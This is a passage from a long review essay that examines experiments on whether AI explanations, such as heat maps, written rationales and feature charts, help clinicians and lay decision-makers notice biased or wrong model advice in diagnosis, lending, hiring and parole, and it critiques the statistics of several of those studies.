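### A model that took old age for pneumonia

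The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and used heat maps, a common kind of explanation for medical images.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, saw the test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician had nine cases. The main comparison uses eight of them: two without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example,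 rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
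| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, heat maps could make the loss slightly worse or reverse more than half of it.

The heat maps did show the flaw. For patients over 80, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. This was harder to recognise than the snow behind the wolf, because the ribs lie across the lungs in a chest X-ray and a clinician could take a bright patch there for a problem in the lung itself. Clinicians could therefore miss the flaw even in what should have been a favourable case for explanations, where the wrong reason was in plain view. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

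Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives an example of how such a model could spread social bias. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may underestimate women's risk, and clinicians who rely on it will miss more cases in women. The trial measured average accuracy, so it shows that clinicians follow a biased model but not how much this widens the gap between groups of patients.

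*Fool Me Once?* (2024), another experiment with chest X-rays, varied the correctness of both the AI's advice and its explanations. Explanations improved people's performance when the advice and explanation were both correct or both wrong. Mostly wrong explanations of correct advice harmed performance. Correct explanations of wrong advice also harmed it, because they persuaded people to agree with the AI.

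### The "false hope" argument

Two years before the Michigan results appeared, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing explanation methods were unlikely to win the trust of medical staff, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when used for individual patients. Supporters had expected all three benefits. The paper also warned against making explanations a condition for using a model in clinics.

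They argue, in part, that an explanation is different from a justification. Even if a heat map shows exactly which cloudy patch led a model to diagnose pneumonia, the doctor still has to decide whether the patch means pneumonia. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust explained AI more even when it is less accurate.

Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend rigorous validation, meaning tests of the model on patients from the hospital that built it and from elsewhere. This would probably have exposed the Michigan team's biased model. A hospital that compared the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each age group, would have found that it predicted pneumonia far too often in patients over 80. But doctors can't use validation, or the certification that Afroogh and colleagues propose, to identify which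 of today's patients the model has got wrong.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that critics of these explanations ask too much of them. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. An approximate explanation could likewise help a doctor predict how a system's output would change if the patient's data changed, and so decide how much weight to give it. Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors can combine explanations with information about who built the system, what data it learned from and where it tends to fail. They see the black box problem as several problems, and they don't think explanations have to solve any of them alone.

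The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because people can check a doctor's reasons in ways they can't check a heat map. A patient can question a doctor who gives a poor reason, and colleagues learn over time whose reasons to believe.

Their best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which the Michigan clinicians failed to do. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrasting results. A lesion is in a particular place, so a radiologist can check the area a heat map highlights. Clinicians have to diagnose the cause of respiratory failure from the patient's history, blood tests and X-ray together,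 and no single spot on the X-ray can confirm it.

### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

Ghassemi later took part in a much larger test of explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department.

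In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark, and answered once with the AI's help and once without. The AI was always right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see only the AI's prediction and its confidence, or to see these with a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

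| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without AI. Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice, and written explanations had the largest effect on both. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by another 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was still higher with written explanations than with the bare prediction because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would lead to lower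 accuracy than the bare prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

The differences between the four groups' overall results were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the extra harm from written explanations was significant, but only modestly (p = .035), and each person saw only two wrong predictions.

Across all the groups, AI help raised average accuracy by 6.1 points, but the gain was about 11 points on harmless moles and only about 1 point on melanomas. The AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms and did little to help them spot cancer.

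Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people did better with poor written explanations than with poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, so they apparently didn't need good reasons to be persuaded. Explanations of wrong predictions usually applied real diagnostic criteria to unclear features, and rarely invented symptoms. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that its two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a lay person can't tell how much of it is normal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might have misled fewer people.

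In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. Predictions without explanations helped them most (25.8 points) and written explanations helped least (17.7 points), although chance could account for that difference. When the AI was wrong, its advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

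Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form their initial opinion.

That account is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. The diagnosis they had in mind was wrong almost nine times out of ten. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one has followed bad advice, but their accuracy doesn't fall. Lay people started at 69.7% accuracy, so theirs could fall much more.

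Xu and colleagues also showed the physicians' photographs to 320 medical students, so that both groups could be compared on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among the students than among the physicians. This is better evidence that experience helps, but a student who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong through ignorance would also count as deferential. The researchers also found that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any advice, and infer that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This finding has the same flaw, because people who know less will get more of the AI's wrong cases wrong themselves, even if they pay it no attention.

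With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice with a written explanation made the match worse for lay people.

Seeing the AI's advice first may also make people more likely to defer to it. Half the participants saw the advice before giving any answer, and the other half answered first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but deferential participants were generally more common among those who saw the advice first. Among physicians who read written explanations, their share was 19 percentage points higher. With 153 physicians divided among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, that difference amounts to only three or four people. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points and not statistically significant.

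In the experiments, AI help also narrowed the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. Without AI, lay people were about 3.3 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and with AI the gap was 1.7 points. Among physicians it narrowed from 4.6 points to 2.9. This comparison is between having AI help and having none, so the improvement can't be credited to explanations. Xu and colleagues had trained the lay people's model to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin, and the people who followed it became more equally accurate too. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed physicians' skin-tone gap but one with 47% accuracy widened it. If explanations make people follow a model more closely, people's judgements should also take on more of the model's fairness or unfairness.

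### Medical students who were right at first

Khanna and colleagues tested their theory that fluent explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. They recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, who made 3,855 decisions. For each of 15 patients, a student read a short description and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs according to how likely each was to be right. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and could redistribute the points. "Accuracy" means the share of points a student gave to the right drug. Students earned more money for placing their points well. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions.

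Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. The net gain was 3.3 points, after weighting the two changes by how often the AI was right or wrong.

The effect depended heavily on the student's first choice. Among students whose first choice was wrong, explaining right advice raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Explaining wrong advice lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3% among those whose first choice was right. These students had already lost most of their confidence in the right drug when given wrong advice without an explanation, and they lost much of the rest when the advice was explained.

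Explanations also made the students more confident. On a scale where 1 means complete certainty, their confidence rose from 0.89 to 0.92 after right advice and from 0.84 to 0.89 after wrong advice. In practice, a doctor who feels certain is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

Khanna and colleagues then divided the students by how accurate and how confident they had been before the advice. Students with low accuracy and high confidence gained most, at 9.9 points overall. Those with high accuracy and low confidence were the only group to do worse overall, by 0.7 points, because they lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with an explanation. The paper calls these two groups "overconfident novices" and "humble experts", but all of them were students, and the "experts" were those who had scored above the middle of the class. The analysis was exploratory, and the test of whether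 accuracy and confidence jointly changed the effect was not significant. Less accurate students also had little room to do worse when the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that careful, capable people suffer most from a persuasive error.

The paper also claims that showing probabilities makes explanations more dangerous. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points that students gave to the right drug by 3.1 percentage points in the first group and 6.6 in the second. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations cancelled much of the benefit of showing probabilities, but students who saw both still gave the right drug a larger share of their points (11.6%) than students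 who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (10.4%).

Khanna and colleagues' estimates of money saved deserve little weight. They estimate that giving explanations to everyone would save $1.82 billion a year, and that giving them only to less competent doctors would save $2.59 billion. They say they multiplied the gain in accuracy by 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. With a gain of 3.3 percentage points, that comes to about $181.5 billion, roughly a hundred times the $1.82 billion they report.

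The comparison between the two policies is also flawed because the estimate for giving explanations only to less competent doctors uses a gain of 4.7 points, though only half of the doctors would receive them. Averaged over all doctors, the gain is about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from giving explanations to everyone. The inputs are doubtful too, since the calculation treats exam questions about prescribing as diagnoses of real patients and gives every error the same cost.

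### Radiologists and the form of the explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion with specialists. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

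Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis. Those who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate than those working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

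Their own figures on wrong advice don't show this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the list, they followed the top suggestion 80.0% of the time. In this experiment, step-by-step reasoning was much safer than a list but no better than a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. As Spitzer and colleagues suggest, the radiologists may have felt that the list covered every possibility.

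The quality of the advice also differed between groups. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, 15 when asked for a single diagnosis, and 13 when asked for a list, counting only the top item. The errors were not always for the same patients. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and the group with the list scored slightly higher. That comparison leaves out the cases where the form of advice mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for errors in the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is reasonable evidence that using GPT-4 this way led to better diagnoses, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning was the cause.

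### When expertise protects

Several of these studies count right answers, which can't show whether a doctor followed wrong advice if the doctor would have been wrong anyway. Where clinicians were accurate to begin with, wrong advice usually made them less accurate. The Michigan clinicians began at 73% accuracy and fell by 11 percentage points with the biased model. The radiologists, though experienced specialists, accepted almost a third of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. Written rationales swayed experts in the MIT Solve competition as easily as they swayed everyone else. Only Xu and colleagues found almost no harm from wrong advice, in a task where physicians had low accuracy to begin with.

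General medical training may also matter less than knowledge of the specific thing an explanation describes. Two studies of melanoma diagnosis gave explanations in terms that dermatologists use. A specialist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though 20 of them did worse with explanations and 34 did better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations also made dermatologists more confident and more trusting, which helps only if they can still spot the AI's errors.

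A broader review gives little reason to assume that explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations for medical images. Most were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias from flaws in the research. Of the 34 that directly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but some of those compared AI with explanations only to no AI, not to AI without explanations. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

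Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no difference, and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used displays designed to make clinicians question the AI. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's answers in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it.

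## Experiments on discrimination in lending, hiring and parole

Experiments on diagnosis mostly count right and wrong answers. In experiments on loans, jobs and parole, researchers can also compare how people treat men and women, or Black and white applicants. Supporters of explanations expect them to help a loan officer notice that a model is biased and override it, making her decisions fairer. But she may notice that the model uses an applicant's sex and still follow its recommendation, or override it for the wrong applicants.

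### Noticing that a model is unfair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied only whether people see a model as unfair. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS often overestimated the risk for Black defendants. Dodge and colleagues trained one simple model on these records and another on a version adjusted so that race had little influence. They showed 160 online workers six predictions each, with one of four kinds of explanation, and asked them to rate each prediction's fairness from 1 to 7.

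Two kinds of explanation were general and showed either how much weight the model gave each input or how often past defendants of each age, race and so on had reoffended. The other two concerned the individual defendant and gave either a counterfactual or a summary of what had happened to similar defendants.

People rated the adjusted model as fairer. They also gave lower fairness ratings to predictions that would have been different for a defendant of another race, and explanations of the individual case exposed these predictions better than general explanations. Counterfactual explanations showed the effect of race most directly, as in one where a defendant called Nolan would have been rated unlikely to reoffend if he had been "Caucasian".

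But such a counterfactual lowered ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants were neutral or thought it fair, and they rated the original model no lower than the adjusted one. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern only after adding people's prior views to their analysis, so it needs confirmation. They also found that general explanations made people who already trusted such software even more confident that it was fair.

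The experiment made race easier to notice than it would be in real use. Changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction in only about 2% of the test cases, all of them close calls, but these made up a third of the cases that participants saw. At the rate in the test cases, a loan officer who read a counterfactual for every application would see race mentioned in about one file in 45. She could easily take it for an oddity, although 10,000 applications would include more than 200 applicants whose prediction depended on their race.

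### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested in one experiment whether people who notice bias also make fairer decisions. They gave 350 US-based participants loan records from Prosper, a lending website, and asked whether each borrower would repay on time.

US lenders may not consider sex, so the records did not include it. The researchers assigned each borrower a sex so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, then trained a model on the result. Some participants saw each borrower's sex. Others saw a college instead, which the model used as a proxy for sex because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

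Each participant judged ten borrowers with the model's advice. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, the women's approval rate divided by the men's. The model's parity was 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a figure below 0.8 as evidence of harm to the disadvantaged group. Some participants also saw a bar chart of feature attributions.

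| Effect of adding explanations | Sex shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (5-point scale) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women approved (percentage points) | −13 | −7 |
| Men approved (percentage points) | −4 (not significant) | 0 |
| Parity between women and men | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the chart showed sex, people noticed the unfairness. They rated the model almost a point lower and more often gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it, yet they approved fewer women than people who had seen no chart. When the chart showed a college, people did not notice the bias, because the chart showed only a proxy for sex, but they still approved fewer women.

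Participants' comments suggest how people come to accept a proxy as a legitimate criterion. Without charts, people judged colleges by reputation, and one had never heard of Kenyon College, which admits both sexes. With charts, some wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not been to a good college, apparently mistaking the model's bias for a fact about the college.

People who saw the bias followed it more. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions. The chart listed six items, so a person who dismissed sex as a reason still had five that looked legitimate. One participant agreed with the prediction that a woman would repay late, citing the many negatives apart from her gender.

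Part of the drop in approvals may also come from how Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" answers, which they treated as agreement with the model. Someone who distrusted a prediction that a woman would repay late, but did not feel able to reverse it, would therefore count as having refused her. People who mentioned gender when judging women did tend to predict repayment on time or answer "neutral". The explanations may have made some people hesitate, and the researchers would have counted that hesitation as bias.

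The charts also raised accuracy, by about 4 percentage points when they showed sex and 2 when they showed a college. In this partly invented data, women were less likely to repay on time, so people who acted on the prejudice were right more often.

### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten borrowers, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model had favoured men and had failed the 0.8 test. Some of the people who saw colleges also learned which colleges had mostly female students. The others read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with postcode as a proxy for race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more borrowers.

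| Change in parity | Sex shown, bias disclosed | College shown, bias disclosed | College shown, bias and link to sex disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure without charts | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Disclosure with charts | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Both together, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Of these changes, only the gains of 0.10 and 0.16 among people who saw colleges and charts were statistically significant. People who knew that the model was biased and could see how much a woman's college had counted against her could reverse that prediction. Those who learned about both the bias and the colleges but had no charts did not know which predictions the bias had affected. They rated the model as less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

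Disclosure therefore helped with the proxy, but mostly by undoing the harm done by the charts. People who saw both the charts and the disclosure were no fairer than people who saw neither. Some could not remember which colleges were women's colleges. Others trusted the model regardless, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Every participant had a disclosure when judging the second set of borrowers, so practice could explain part of the improvement. However, people without charts had the same practice and improved less. The warning may also have made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see.

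A bank that knows enough to warn its officers could try to correct the model instead. Goyal and colleagues agree that this would be better, but point out that many organisations use models they cannot alter.

### Fairer results without better judgement

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations can make results fairer even when people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software for similar tasks when looking for candidates online, and this software tends to make mistakes that match stereotypes.

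The AI was right about eight biographies and wrong about six, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group saw only its answers. The second also saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the third also saw highlights, but on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The highlights came from two real models, one trained on each kind of word. The researchers had chosen biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups received the same advice.

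People rated the model that used job-related words as much fairer than the one that used gendered words (3.53 versus 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5). Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, but the extra overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words and 56.9% with job-related words, differences that could easily be due to chance.

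The explanations did change how errors were split between men and women. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words halved the gap to 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often for women and more often for men. They overrode the AI more often when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, and also widened the gap between the shares of men and women teachers mistaken for professors.

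A smaller gap therefore does not prove better judgement. Someone who always followed this AI would misjudge three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 points. Someone who tossed a coin would on average have no gap, but would be right only 50% of the time, compared with 57% for following the AI. An employer may still prefer a more even spread of errors, particularly if it means that qualified women hear about more jobs, but its recruiters would be no better at recognising a wrong recommendation.

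People who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it fairest. But the balance between good and bad overrides was the same at every level of perceived fairness.

Schoeffer and colleagues add that a model's use of gender is an unreliable sign of unfairness. Suppose a bank's model has learned that women with short credit histories repay more reliably than men with similar histories, so it counts gender in these women's favour. A loan officer who sees gender in the list of reasons and overrides the model on principle could turn down women who would have repaid. The model may also use a proxy for gender even when gender is not on the list.

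Goyal and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues both showed people that a model used gender. Approvals of women fell in Goyal's experiment, while errors became more even between men and women in Schoeffer's. The form of the explanation may account for much of this difference. Goyal's chart showed sex alongside ordinary financial reasons, while Schoeffer's highlights marked gendered words but not job-related ones, so people saw no respectable reason for the advice. The results are not direct opposites, because Goyal's experiment measured fairness by approval rates and Schoeffer's by error rates. Most real explanations are probably more like Goyal's chart, because a model that uses a protected feature or a proxy usually uses many other inputs too.

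### Not wanting to know

Participants in these experiments could not choose whether to see explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) also examined whether people want them. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. They were more likely to override the AI's advice when explanations revealed that it had penalised women or non-White borrowers, although following the advice would have earned the lender more.

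When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, however, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance. A loan officer who hasn't seen that the model marked a woman down for her gender can refuse her and protect the bonus without feeling guilty. Participants avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This supports Chan's reading, because people who found explanations tedious would have skipped the financial ones too.

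Many lenders reward staff for loans that are repaid. If such a lender puts its explanations behind a button, officers may leave them unopened when the explanations might reveal the model's prejudice. Requiring officers to read them would prevent this, but Goyal's results suggest that officers might then follow the model's prejudice more closely.

People may also avoid explanations because they misjudge their usefulness. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and improved their decisions. Suppose a loan officer has learned from a phone call that an applicant's temporary job has just become permanent, and the model predicts default. If the explanation shows that the prediction is based on temporary work, that reason no longer applies and she should probably approve the loan. If it shows that the prediction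 is based on heavy debts, her information matters much less. To see that the explanation is worth reading, she has to work out in advance what she would do in each case. Chan found that people failed to reason this way.

### After the AI is gone

People who work with a biased model may carry its bias into decisions they later make alone. Explanations that make the bias look reasonable could strengthen this effect. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing. Explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they no longer had the AI's predictions or explanations.

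Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found something close to the opposite in hiring. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendation, then 20 alone again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In each round, 14 of the 20 pairs were a man and a woman. For these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to half the participants and the woman to the other half.

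Some participants also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if her education score had been higher. The explanation always cited a qualification in which the rejected candidate was weaker, never gender. These explanations were plausible but false, because the "AI" was a fixed rule that favoured one gender and a higher education score would not have changed its recommendation.

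Kuhl and Bush had 294 participants left after excluding people whose answers suggested inattention. These participants followed about 70% of the AI's recommendations, and explanations made no significant difference to this or to their trust in the AI. When asked in an optional question whether they had noticed anything about the AI, only eight mentioned any systematic bias. Others may have noticed it without writing it down, but about two-thirds of participants described something they had noticed, and 51 guessed at other patterns, such as a preference for education or for the candidate on the left.

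Kuhl and Bush compared people's choices before and after working with the AI to test whether they had adopted its bias. People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had read explanations shifted towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations made people resist the AI's influence, perhaps without realising it, and overcompensate. They do not regard this as a success, because one bias may have replaced another.

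The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the failure to notice. Only pairs with equal total scores could show a preference for one gender, and only 130 people had such pairs both before and after working with the AI. That averages a little over 30 people in each of the four groups, and many of them probably had only a few relevant choices.

The finding also rests on a single test, which showed that the AI's bias affected people with and without explanations differently (p = .003). That test would also have been significant if people without explanations had adopted the bias and people with explanations had not changed. Kuhl and Bush did not test each group's shift separately. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that explanations changed how a biased AI affected people, and weaker evidence that they reversed its effect.

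The rental and hiring experiments used different tasks, so both results could be right even though they disagree. The hiring experiment measured people's choices immediately after they had used the AI, in a session of about half an hour, whereas a loan officer may use the same model for years. Participants in the hiring experiment who saw no explanations appear to have picked up a bias in 20 decisions, and almost none of them reported seeing it. Banks would therefore need to check what longer exposure does.

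### A claim that explanations make decisions fairer

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in favour of explanations in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people in the US, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, to grant or deny parole. The cases came from the Broward County records, but the researchers copied each criminal history across Black and white men and women, so no group had a worse record than another.

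Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a "fairness explanation", in varying order. The explanation was a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was between ethnic groups and how much each input contributed to the bias. It resembled Goyal's disclosure more than an ordinary list of reasons for one decision. The researchers used no real model. They generated the charts from random numbers and balanced the recommendations so that half were right.

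They then calculated how differently each person had treated the groups. For example, someone who was right about 75% of Black candidates and 50% of white candidates had an accuracy gap of 25 points, and so did someone with the reverse result. The average gaps by race and by sex were largest when people worked alone and smallest when they had the explanations. The differences between the three conditions were statistically significant on seven of the ten measures. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions significantly fairer.

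However, people judged 8 cases on their own, 16 with the AI's recommendations and 32 with the explanations, and luck produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Suppose someone has no prejudice and is right 60% of the time about everyone. With four candidates of each race, she might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 of each race, her lucky and unlucky answers mostly even out. The gaps of different people can't cancel out, because every gap is counted as positive, whichever race it favours.

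The paper does not work out how large these gaps should be, but the calculation is short. If m is the number of cases per race, the chance of getting exactly k of them right is:

P(k) = [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ᵐ⁻ᵏ

The average gap from luck alone is then:

average gap = (1/m) × Σ |j − k| × P(j) × P(k)

Here j and k are the numbers of correct answers for the two races, and the sum covers every combination of j and k from 0 to m. The 60% figure is realistic because average accuracy was between 59% and 60.2% in all three conditions. The same calculation applies to sex, since half the candidates were women.

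| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases judged | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Cases per group (m) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap from luck alone (points) | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Reported accuracy gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Reported accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

People who had no prejudice and did not respond to the explanations would have shown much the same decline. The reported gaps are mostly a little smaller than the calculated ones, probably because the calculation treats every case as equally hard. Luck has less influence on the total if some cases are easy and others very difficult.

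The racial gaps in how often people denied parole are also about what chance would produce. If people denied parole to half the candidates regardless of race, the average gaps would be 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0 points. The reported gaps were 27.1, 18.8 and 14.4. Chance has an even larger effect on measures that use only some of the candidates. When people worked alone, they saw two candidates of each race who had not reoffended, so the gap in how often a person wrongly denied parole could only be 0, 50 or 100 points.

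Daish and colleagues considered the unequal numbers of cases by running a simulation with made-up data before the experiment, and they report that the variability introduced by the design was not significant. They give no figures, and their conclusion is hard to reconcile with a gap that luck alone cuts by half. They adopted positive-only gaps after pilot studies so that opposite biases would not cancel out. If the simulation let opposite gaps cancel, it would have missed the problem, since such gaps average zero however many cases there are.

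The charts concerned only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank about as much as the gap between races, which also points to luck. Daish and colleagues say they cannot explain why people became fairer on so many measures. Unequal numbers of cases would have this effect, because every gap shrinks as the number of cases grows.

Their claim that explanations improved performance has a similar weakness. Overall accuracy did not change, but the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% when people worked alone to 62.8% with the explanations. The first figure is odd because half the candidates had reoffended and people were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The average can be as low as 45.3% only because the researchers calculated the share for each person first and then averaged the results. With eight cases,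 someone might deny parole only once or twice, and one mistake would then reduce that person's share to 0% or 50%.

None of this proves that fairness explanations don't work. An even-handed AI can narrow gaps between groups, as AI help did for light and dark skin in the dermatology experiments, and people who know about a bias may correct for it, as some of Goyal's participants did. But the parole experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of more cases. The researchers might be able to run a fairer test on the same data by drawing eight cases at random from each condition for each person, balanced by race, sex and reoffending, and checking whether the gap is still smaller with the explanations.

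## Experiments on people's existing beliefs

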